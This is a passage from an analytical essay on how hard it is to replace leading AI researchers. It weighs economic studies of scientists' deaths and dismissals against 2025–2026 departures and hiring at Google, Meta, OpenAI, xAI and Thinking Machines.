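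*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. The same percentage loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

The two findings about departments are compatible because a department's output includes the work of the people it lost, while the study of colleagues counted only the work of those who stayed. Departments could not fill most of the vacancies straight away, but output should have returned to normal if they had later found equally good successors. The lasting shortfall is therefore evidence that they did not fully replace the people they lost. It probably overstates how hard replacement is in ordinary times, because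 German universities were all looking for replacements at once, in a country that had just expelled many of the best candidates and barred others from applying.

### What a firm loses

The broadest evidence on companies comes from Jäger and Heining (2022). *How Substitutable Are Workers?* analysed 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. It used changes in co-workers' pay after each death as an indirect measure of how hard the person was to replace, and did not measure output.

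After a worker died, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. Their pay would not have changed if the employer could have immediately hired an identical outsider at the same wage. The increases went mainly to people in the same occupation as the person who died. Their employer now needed them more, since they could do the missing work better or more cheaply than an outsider. But when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, people in other occupations were paid less, apparently because their work was worth less without that worker's.

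Jäger and Heining infer that replacing a worker is costly, and more so when the skills are specialised or few suitable workers are available locally. In a later version, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used a model of hiring to estimate the cost and again found it to be large. Elite AI researchers are specialised and few in number, so they should be among the most expensive workers to replace. The awards OpenAI gave its remaining researchers in 2025, while Meta was hiring their colleagues, resemble the rise in co-workers' pay in Germany. However, Meta was also trying to recruit many of the researchers who received awards, which would explain the awards just as well.

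### How a field recovers when collaborators do not

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested whether losing a star scientist harms the star's whole field. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, 41 per cent of them suddenly. For each recent paper from a star's laboratory, they used an algorithm to gather papers on closely related topics by any author. This gave 3,076 small subfields, averaging about 76 papers each by the time of the star's death. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones in which the star was still alive.

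Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The total rose because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers.

| Who wrote the papers | Share before the death | Change | Effect on the subfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3% |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **+5.4%** |

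The economists directly estimated that the total rose by 5.2 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The extra papers by non-collaborators took about five years to make up fully for those the collaborators no longer wrote. These counts exclude the star's own papers, so a subfield could still have shrunk if the star had written a large share of its work.

The number of new papers among the most cited 1 per cent of their year rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research and on research from outside the subfield.

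This explains how a field can do well while the star's collaborators do badly for years. The collaborators had built their work on the star's ideas, and after the death they had no equally good source of new ones. The newcomers had never relied on the star's ideas and brought their own, and some had apparently stayed away only because the star was there. Entry rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, compared with 4 per cent for the less cited. Azoulay and colleagues attribute this difference to outsiders' reluctance to challenge a leading figure. Few stars could have kept rivals out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a federal grant committee and another three had edited a journal. Fewer outsiders arrived where the star's collaborators controlled more of the funding.

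The study does not show that the field was better off without the star. In Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin said the researchers were not claiming that stars are bad for science. The fields in the study had already had years of a star's work, so it cannot show what they would have looked like if that person had never entered them. If the newcomers would otherwise have done equally good work in another subfield, some of the field's gain was also a loss to that subfield.

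### From medical schools to AI labs

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams, as in particle physics. Frontier AI research looks more like particle physics than medical school research, so the percentages above are at best a rough guide to what a lab would lose.

In a large team, one person's absence makes less difference to total output. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and losing one would reduce the output of 20 close collaborators by 10 per cent each. That equals the work of two average researchers, or 0.2 per cent of the lab's research. If the lab spends $20 billion a year on research compute and its results fall in proportion, the collaborators' lost output alone would be worth about $40 million a year. This is below Meta's largest reported offers but well above what labs pay most researchers.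 The figure could be much higher for someone who sets the direction for hundreds of people, because the life scientists in these studies mostly had no such authority over their co-authors.

Secrecy probably makes losing a researcher worse for a lab, because only people who already work there can pick up an unpublished method where its expert left off. By contrast, outsiders who moved into a dead biologist's subfield could read everything the biologist had published. Secrecy also makes the loss hard to measure, since publications are a poor record of what a researcher at such a lab achieves.

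AI research moves much faster than biology. In the life sciences, co-authors' losses took three or four years to show, and outsiders took about five years to fill the gap. In AI, five other companies had reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's. AI should recover from most losses far sooner than biology did. Collaborators should also depend on a lost colleague's ideas for less time, because everyone has to learn new methods anyway.

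Concentrated compute could make losing a researcher either less damaging or more so. On an LSE blog, Waldinger cautioned that science now relies much more on expensive equipment than it did in the 1930s, so the finding that people mattered more than buildings may not hold today. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, note that economists usually recommend raising research productivity by investing in people and access to knowledge, and that this advice rests on studies of human knowledge, including several described here. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab leaves the chips behind, and a successor can use them the next day. That should make most researchers easier to replace than a 1930s chemist. But if the person who left decided how to use a tenth of the chips, a successor with slightly worse judgement would waste a great deal of money.

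The largest difference is that researchers who leave an AI lab usually join or found another, taking most of their knowledge to a competitor, whereas a death removes that knowledge from the whole field. A resignation therefore hurts the first lab more than a death would, because a rival gains, but the field may lose almost nothing. In this respect the German dismissals are a closer parallel than the deaths. After Göttingen dismissed Richard Courant, he founded a leading mathematical institute in New York, so mathematics kept his expertise even though Germany lost it.

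Rivals can also limit the damage to collaborators by hiring several of them together. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, followed American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who had depended most on a team later produced fewer and less influential patents, but inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. A lab that hires a whole team may therefore preserve the shared experience that Jaravel and colleagues found valuable, while the old employer loses all of it at once.

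All of these studies concern people who were already in place, so they are better evidence about resignations than about declined offers. A researcher who has spent five years at a lab has collaborators who rely on their ideas and a shared history that no successor can bring. A candidate who declines an offer has neither at that lab, and neither does the person hired instead. The lab loses the partnerships the candidate would have built, but the replacement would build some too. For researchers of equal ability, the losses in these studies therefore probably overstate what a lab loses when a candidate declines an offer.

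## What happened to labs that lost or bought leading researchers?

Since 2020 most frontier labs have lost leading researchers, paid heavily for other labs' people, or both. The models they released afterwards give a rough idea of how much the labs depended on those people. This evidence is weaker than the studies of sudden deaths, because researchers choose when to leave and labs usually change other things at the same time.

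The best independent measure for 2026 is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, used in its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The index combines nine tests in areas such as reasoning, science, coding and office work. The company sometimes revises it, so comparing ranks across months is safer than comparing scores. But a lab can drop several places because its rivals improved, even if its own models didn't get worse.

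### Google and Noam Shazeer, 2021 to 2025

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, first left Google in 2021. He had helped build an early chatbot, LaMDA, and left in frustration because Google was slow to turn it into a product, according to Kahn (2026) in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" to catch up.

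Google would probably have been late to release a chatbot even if Shazeer had stayed, because the caution that drove him out also kept its chatbot off the market. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google would not release it for fear of disrupting its main business.

Shazeer returned in 2024 through the Character.AI deal and became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. In late 2025 Gemini 3 took first place on the index, and this time OpenAI declared the code red. The recovery fits the idea that Shazeer was hard to replace, but Google had also merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, and its co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement to work on AI.

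Google's lead did not last, even though Shazeer was still there. Kahn reports that by June 2026 its best models often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese labs such as Zhipu and MiniMax.

### The departures of summer 2026

Shazeer announced in mid-June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) describes his work there as research into methods of building models. Within days, John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

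Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company on August 5. He had joined in 1999 and helped build much of its computing infrastructure. He founded a start-up, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals had both co-led Gemini, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026). Their departures meant that Gemini had lost three of its four leaders in seven weeks. Also on August 5, DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, handed the daily running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the only remaining Gemini co-lead. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the changes the biggest among AI executives since OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023.

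Meanwhile, Google had promised its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but missed that date and another in July. By August, according to Kan and colleagues, it had quietly cancelled the model.

The causes of the delay predated the departures. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that engineers at DeepMind blamed weak coding ability. One of them traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat. Shazeer left for OpenAI about a year later.

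The poor results also helped cause the departures. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly out of frustration at being behind and partly to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

Staff also blamed low morale for the delay, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google disputed this, saying that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90 per cent of people offered an AI job accepted. These figures count everyone equally, so Google could still have lost a few people who mattered a great deal.

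### What Alphabet's share price can show

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 5 per cent on June 22 after the news about Shazeer and Jumper. At one point they were down more than 7 per cent, according to 财联社's *OpenAI、Anthropic左右开弓挖人 谷歌遭遇近一年最惨一跌* (2026). *Alphabet-Schock* (2026), a German market report, put the loss in value at $225 billion, 750 times the largest pay package Meta reportedly offered anyone at OpenAI.

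Some of the fall had other causes. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) reports that a California court had refused Google and YouTube a new trial after a jury found their platforms addictive by design, and that investors were worried about the cost of AI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) records that Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also fell that day, and the Nasdaq lost 1.3 per cent. 财联社 adds that Alphabet had raised $141 billion from lenders and investors since October, and that Microsoft seemed to be starting a price war.

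The timing makes it hard to treat the fall in the share price as a measure of how much investors valued the two researchers' work. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, reported Shazeer's move before US markets opened on Thursday, June 18, so investors had a day to react to the loss of a Gemini leader before the fall on Monday. That fall followed the news about Jumper, who was best known for work on proteins. Investors were probably more alarmed that two stars had left in a week, which suggested that insiders had lost confidence in Google.

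Investors reacted to bad news about Gemini even when nobody left. Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues* reports that Alphabet's shares dropped nearly 3 per cent in July on a report that the new model was late. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) reports that they closed down 4.03 per cent at $362.43 on the day of Dean's departure. That implies a price of about $378 the day before, compared with roughly $367 before the June fall. Alphabet had reported strong growth in its cloud business in between. The June loss was therefore a poor estimate of lasting damage, since the shares had recovered within seven weeks.

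### Gemini's recovery

Outside experts expected further decline after the departures. In August Kan and colleagues, who analyse the AI and chip industries, ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and put Google's chances of producing the best model again at "basically zero". They blamed slow, timid management and poor allocation of computing power, and said Dean and Shazeer had not been the problem.

Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to selected users less than two months later. It scored 53 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's last large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google made it generally available on October 13. In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch had considered the release at all likely only from five months after that date. On October 16, FutureSearch forecast that a Gemini model would first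 lead the index around November 2027. Gemini 4 Carbon did so twelve days later, although only selected users had access.

| Date | Gemini's standing | Gemini's leaders still at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | First on the index | Shazeer, Dean, Vinyals, Kavukcuoglu |
| Early June 2026 | Often outside the top five on leaderboards | Shazeer, Dean, Vinyals, Kavukcuoglu |
| After August 5, 2026 | Behind five or six other labs on the index | Kavukcuoglu |
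| September 30, 2026 | Among the top three labs on the index | Kavukcuoglu |
| October 28, 2026 | First on the index | Kavukcuoglu |
| November 18, 2026 | Third on the index | Kavukcuoglu |

Google lost first place while all four leaders were there and regained it with only one. This rules out a simple link between their presence and Google's rank, but it does not show that Google could do without them, because a large model takes many months to build. According to FutureSearch, Alphabet confirmed in July that pretraining of Gemini 4 had begun. Dean and Vinyals were still at Google then. Shazeer had left a few weeks earlier, but the team must have chosen much of the design and data before pretraining started. Gemini 4 is therefore partly the work of the people who left. The first large Google model planned without them will probably not appear until 2027.

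The later stages of training are a better test of the people who stayed. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It could hardly have pretrained each one from scratch in that time, so they probably share a base model and differ mainly in later training. Carbon came out four weeks after Argon and scored 126 Elo points higher on a test of office work, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about two out of three direct comparisons. Kavukcuoglu's team apparently made this improvement after the other leaders had gone.

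Google's explanation for Gemini's recovery was more computing power and organisational investment, to which its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) attributed Argon's above-trend score on an internal measure of capability, according to Decrypt's account in October. Other evidence supports the claim about computing power. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Alphabet raised its 2026 capital spending forecast in July to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an October interview that the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that frontier research could have the chips, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*.

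The company had an interest in this explanation because it can keep buying chips but cannot bring back Dean. Even if correct, the explanation covers only why Argon did better than the trend. With the same chips and all four leaders, Gemini 4 might have been even better or arrived earlier.

Dean's departure is also a weak test because the separation was only partial. Google is investing in Discovery Loop, supplying it with computing power and planning joint research, according to 凤凰网. Google may still benefit from some of the work Dean's team does there.

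### What Meta got for its money

Meta, by contrast, tried to reach the frontier by hiring. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and shortly afterward Zuckerberg began recruiting for Meta Superintelligence Labs. The head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that by August 2026 Meta ranked above Google on the index. But in November the top three models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Meta's best model ranked no higher than fourth. The hiring campaign may have helped Meta catch up within about a year, but it did not give Meta the lead.

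Several labs that had not hired in this way did about as well. Artificial Analysis published these results in October for the same test of office work:

| Model | Elo rating | The lab and its researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1678 | Chinese start-up in a market where top pay is far below Meta's offers |
| Meta's Muse Wonder | 1659 | Hired heavily from rivals in 2025 |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 1638 | Lost at least half of its founders |
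| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 1609 | Lost three of Gemini's four leaders |

These differences are small. On the usual scale, a model that leads by *D* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of direct comparisons, so Muse Wonder would beat Grok 4.7 about 53 per cent of the time and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 47 per cent. This is only one test, and Carbon came last of these four on it while leading the overall index. But if star researchers were decisive, the lab that had bought the most of them should have stood out more clearly from labs that had lost theirs or never paid such prices.

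The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta, which started further behind than Google. Its new researchers may have prevented a much worse result. But Meta was also acquiring enormous amounts of computing power, partly by committing to rent Google's AI chips, so the improvement was not all due to the recruits.

Meta has not published a count of the recruits who left. WIRED reported that at least three researchers resigned within two months of the new lab's launch, and that two of them went back to OpenAI after less than a month. A year later, Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that several prized recruits had soon left, some for OpenAI. Recruits who leave this soon have little time to improve a model themselves, though they can still pass on what they learned at their previous lab.

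Google's own purchases also had mixed results. It hired the leaders of the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025, but coding was still Gemini's main weakness a year later. By October 2026, Google's Carbon was second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate index of coding ability. The Windsurf hires may have needed 15 months to make a difference, or Google may have improved mainly because it began to prioritize coding.

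### OpenAI and the rivals its staff founded

OpenAI has lost senior people more often than any other leading lab, and the earliest departures are the most informative because their effects have had the most time to show. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic. Several of them had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, so OpenAI lost much of the team behind its main research strategy.

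The loss did not visibly slow OpenAI. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later, and GPT-4 remained the strongest public model for about a year. Either the remaining staff could carry on the strategy without the people who devised it, or the departing team had already done the hardest part.

The departures hurt OpenAI most by creating a competitor, Anthropic. In November 2026, the two models ahead of Google's on the index were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI in valuation and commercial success. Comparing OpenAI's models before and after 2021 would miss this harm, because it came through a rival's success and took years to appear.

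The departures that led to Anthropic may well have sped up progress in the field. The founders' reputations helped raise the money for Anthropic's early growth, though investors would otherwise have put some of it into other AI companies. A third strong competitor also puts pressure on the others to release models sooner. The founders left partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, so whether the departures did good or harm depends on both how much Anthropic's safety work has achieved and how much the company has sped up AI development.

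Another group of leaders left OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, later founded Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, four months after Sutskever left and two weeks before Murati did, so both were at OpenAI for much of its development. OpenAI's models then stayed at or near the frontier until late 2025, when Gemini 3 overtook them.

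By then Sutskever had been gone for about 18 months, which is roughly when delayed damage might appear. Kan and colleagues mention that OpenAI had had problems with pretraining but had overcome them by July 2026. Losing its chief scientist could have contributed to those problems, but no public evidence shows that it did, and Google had been improving quickly at the same time. If the loss did contribute, the damage was temporary, since OpenAI was back among the top two a year later.

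A less famous departure may have mattered more to Google than some departures that moved its share price. Kan and colleagues describe an engineer known as Tibo, who left in July 2024 after nine years at Google and DeepMind. Tibo joined OpenAI, co-led its first team for coding agents and now heads its coding product, Codex. Google then fell behind in coding. Tibo might never have had the same opportunity at Google, so the company did not necessarily lose what OpenAI gained. But the case suggests lists of star departures can miss the people whose absence matters most, because nobody knows in advance which line of work will become important.

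### Founders who left xAI and Thinking Machines

Elon Musk founded xAI with 11 others in 2023. At least half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, including Igor Babuschkin, Christian Szegedy and Jimmy Ba. Its Grok 4 briefly led the index in July 2025. By August 2026, xAI was behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google. xAI lost ground as its founders left, but Google lost more ground over a similar period with all of Gemini's leaders still in place.

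xAI also had exceptional access to chips, thanks to Musk's money and very fast construction of data centres. Its record shows that a lab can lose many of its founders and still produce competitive models if it has enough computing power. A poorer lab might not have survived the same losses.

Thinking Machines' co-founders have moved between labs quickly. Lilian Weng announced in July 2026 that she was leaving because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios. Another, Barret Zoph, left OpenAI in 2024 to help found the company, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 to lead sales to businesses, and had left again by June, Kahn reports. Andrew Tulloch, also a co-founder, had gone to Meta.

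Losing a leading researcher probably harms a start-up more than a large lab, because a start-up has fewer people who can take over and investors may have backed it mainly for its founders. 万 describes an extreme case in China, where Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, raised money at a $2 billion valuation before the new company had announced a name or a product. If Lin left, investors would have little reason to value the company near that price.

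### Resilience or delayed damage?

These cases may show that a large lab can withstand the loss of almost anyone. OpenAI, xAI and Google all lost people whom outsiders considered central, and all three were still producing some of the world's best models in late 2026. It could also be that losing such people does real damage, but the damage comes late and growing computing power hides it.

Growth in computing power could hide much of the effect of losing a research leader. Suppose a lab triples its computing power each year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2026, and better methods triple what it gets from each unit of compute. Its effective compute, the product of the two, then grows ninefold a year. If the lab loses a research leader and its methods improve more slowly, its effective compute will still more than triple each year as long as its computing power keeps tripling.

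| Slowdown in the lab's algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute over a year | How far behind the lab would be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9-fold | – |
| 10% | 8.1-fold | 18 days |
| 30% | 6.5-fold | 55 days |
| 100% | 3-fold | 6 months |

A lab that stopped inventing anything would still end the year with three times the effective compute it started with, so its new models would look impressive beside its old ones. Comparing the lab with its rivals is more informative, because their computing power is growing too. But Google rose from sixth or seventh place among labs to first in less than three months. With swings that large, nobody could detect an 18-day delay from the rankings, and even a 55-day delay might go unnoticed.

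The effects calculated earlier for individual researchers are even smaller. If this lab replaced its research chief with a runner-up who made its results 3.6 per cent worse, it would be set back by about six days a year, too little to show in any ranking.

The rankings are therefore good evidence that a rich lab doesn't collapse when a few famous people leave, but poor evidence that those people made no difference. Google's departures were only a few months old in November 2026, so the rankings can't yet show the kind of slow damage that dead scientists' co-authors suffered. Even in a fast-moving field, a lab can keep following its former leaders' plans for some time.

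Lab leaders act as if their researchers are hard to replace. Pichai reportedly tried several times to persuade Dean's group to stay. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called keeping the team stable the company's greatest risk, according to 万. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model lists nearly 300 authors, and ten core researchers among them had already left. They made up only about 3 per cent of the list but included important contributors to several of the company's main lines of research. Managers know more than outsiders about who does what, but they also have other reasons to resist departures, such as the effect on investors and remaining colleagues.

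Losing several researchers at once probably hurts a lab more than losing the same number one at a time. When one leader leaves, colleagues who know the work can take over, as Kavukcuoglu did at Google, but each further departure leaves fewer people who can. Axios notes that research depends on trust and institutional knowledge, and that frequent moves interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

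### Where the leavers went

Almost all the researchers in these cases left their labs but stayed in AI. Shazeer and Weng went to OpenAI, Jumper to Anthropic and Tulloch to Meta, while Amodei, Sutskever, Murati and Dean founded AI companies. The field may even have gained from these moves, if the researchers took useful methods with them or found more freedom and computing power at their new companies.

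The rankings rarely show an effect when a lab loses a leading researcher, even though a competitor often gains what the lab lost, and this is some evidence that labs are resilient. But Shazeer's move to OpenAI offers little guidance to someone considering giving up capabilities work altogether, because both he and his replacement were still building frontier models afterward.

Lab rankings cannot measure a loss to the whole field. If ten leading researchers at each frontier lab left AI on the same day, every lab might slow down by a similar amount, and their ranking would hardly change.

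## When someone declines a lab job, who takes it?

Many leading researchers have turned down particular jobs, though they have never left AI all at once. Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign is the best-documented case of such refusals, because journalists reported both who turned the company down and whom it hired.

### Who refused Meta and who said yes

Meta failed to recruit Noam Brown, a prominent researcher at OpenAI, and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg report that Calcalist cites. Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect, and a year later he was running DeepMind's day-to-day operations.

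Two founders refused to sell their companies. Ilya Sutskever kept Safe Superintelligence independent, although his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati turned down an offer for Thinking Machines Lab. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees, and that none of them left. Probably fewer turned down a firm offer, since a Meta spokesman says in TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) that the company made offers to only "a handful of people" there.

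Meta had more success at OpenAI, where it contacted over 100 people and hired at least ten. Recruiters contact many people who never get an offer, so these figures don't show that nine in ten refused. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) names Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi among the first to move. According to Outlook Business, Meta also hired Jack Rae from Google DeepMind and Johan Schalkwyk from the start-up Sesame AI. It hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had both worked at Meta for years before. Nearly everyone named here already worked at a frontier lab.

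Several people apparently declined the job of chief scientist at Meta's new superintelligence group before the company filled it. At the start of July 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he had "lost track" of how many of them Meta had tried to hire for the job, and that Meta had gone "quite far down their list" in staffing the group (Fortune, 2025). About three weeks later, Zuckerberg gave the job to Zhao, who had helped build the original ChatGPT (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

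If Altman was right, the refusals left Meta with a chief scientist, Zhao, who had spent three years at the same lab as the people who turned it down. They may still have delayed Meta, since Altman also said the company had been pursuing his staff for a "super long time". Altman had an obvious interest in describing the people who left as second choices, and no public evidence shows whether any of those who refused would have done the job better than Zhao.

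### Refusals that did not last

Andrew Tulloch, Meta's main target at Thinking Machines, has twice chosen not to join a lab, then joined it later. In 2016 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to hire him as one of its first employees. Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, as Meta was then called, while OpenAI was offering recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. He stayed at Facebook, but joined OpenAI seven years later. In the summer of 2025 he refused a package from Meta that could reportedly have reached $1.5 billion, but by the end of the year he was working there on undisclosed terms.

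Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on September 9 that he had delayed leaving until the company launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. According to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, the Wall Street Journal then reported that he was joining Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this.

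Meta eventually hired seven of Thinking Machines' founding members, TechCrunch reports. Thinking Machines replaced some of them with people from Meta. One was Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the widely used machine learning software PyTorch, who became Thinking Machines' chief technology officer. The company also recruited from OpenAI and Anthropic, and grew to about 140 employees.

Other founders moved several times. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reports that Barret Zoph also left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned, then moved to Google. When people change employers this often, declining an offer may only delay the move, in which case an estimate that treats the refusal as permanent will overstate what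 the lab lost.

### Staying at a rival or leaving frontier work

Brown stayed at OpenAI, and everyone else named above who turned Meta down also stayed in frontier AI. Their refusals, like moves between labs, can't show what happens when a candidate leaves frontier work altogether.

If the person who takes the job comes from another lab, that lab may need a replacement too. Suppose a candidate would produce 100 units of progress a year at lab A but decides to leave the field. Lab A hires someone from lab B who produces 90. Lab B replaces that person with someone from lab C who produces 70, and lab C hires a newcomer who produces 40.

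| Lab | Output with the candidate in the field | Output without the candidate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| **All three** | **260** | **200** | **60** |

The field loses 60 units a year, the difference between the candidate and the newcomer, even though lab A's managers would be right to say they had found someone almost as good. If lab C would have hired the newcomer anyway, because it takes every good applicant it can find, nobody fills the last gap and the field loses the full 100.

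The example assumes that people are equally productive wherever they work, but the strongest people tend to move to the labs with the most compute, where they can achieve more. This would reduce the loss. Even so, to estimate what the field would lose if someone left frontier work, it is better to compare them with the least experienced person a lab would hire as a result than with the runner-up for their post.

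Well-documented departures from frontier work are rarer than moves between labs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. TNW points out that Anthropic was reportedly hiring Tulloch the same week. No one has suggested that Tulloch replaced Coxon, but a lab that can attract someone like Tulloch can probably fill most vacancies. Hiring from Meta also creates a vacancy there.

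### How many people could do the work?

Guesses at the size of the talent pool range from about 100 people to hundreds of thousands. The lowest appears in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary in which a venture capitalist recalls a remark by an unnamed technologist. 华尔街见闻 quotes a recruiter identified as York and a member of ByteDance's HR staff. Fortune (2025) mentions "estimates" without saying whose they are. The highest guess comes from Altman's CNBC interview, which Fortune (2025) reported in August.

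| Number of people | Whose guess | When | Skill meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 worldwide | Unnamed technologist | Before early 2025 | Knowing how to make a state-of-the-art model |
| About 200 in China | York, a recruiter | 2026 | Leading large-scale pretraining |
| A few hundred | ByteDance personnel staff | 2024 | Being a core researcher worth recruiting |
| About 2,000 worldwide | Not stated | July 2025 | Pushing the boundaries of language models and advanced AI research |
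| Thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands | Sam Altman | August 2025 | Being capable of superintelligence research |

None of these people explained how they got their number, and several had a stake in the answer. Altman, for example, was losing staff to a rival that was trying to recruit what he called "a few shiny names".

The guesses differ partly because they count different groups. The technologist and York counted people who already know how to build a leading model, while Altman counted people who could do such work if someone found them. A lab with an urgent vacancy has to choose from the first group, but over several years it can draw on the second. The first group has also grown. According to the Brookings commentary, more people could make a leading model by early 2025 than when the technologist spoke, and York's figure for China alone is twice the technologist's for the world.

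A few hundred people is a large pool for one post. If their ability followed a bell curve, the best two would differ by only about 0.3 standard deviations, as in Wiblin's simulations. But most of them already have jobs they like. Field (2025), in *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, quotes an industry source who believes that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers could afford to retire, so money alone won't move them. OpenAI researchers who turned Meta down said they thought OpenAI was closer to human-level AI, or that they didn't want their work to serve an advertising business. A lab that knows of 200 suitable people may find that only ten are willing to come.

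### Why experience is scarcer than ability

A researcher can learn the theory of pretraining from papers, but needs access to someone's chips to practise it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists talent, data and computing power among the scarce resources that keep new companies out of the market. Talent and computing power are closely connected, because people can learn to run a very large cluster only at an employer that has one.

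In China, people in the industry look for researchers who have trained models on 10,000 chips at once. According to 华尔街见闻, only a few big companies and top laboratories have the chips and data to provide that experience, and very few of their employees get to direct a run. Liu Yu, a former research director at the AI company SenseTime, had used more than 4,000 chips to train models in 2024, when experience with even 1,000 was scarce. When he left to found a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away.

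Suppose ten labs each carry out two very large training runs a year, and each run has five leading roles, which makes 100 roles in total. Labs prefer people who have done the job before, so suppose veterans fill 80 of them. Only 20 newcomers a year then gain the experience. If 300 people already have it, that group grows by less than 7 per cent a year. The number of training runs limits how many newcomers gain experience, so doubling the number of applicants would not raise that number.

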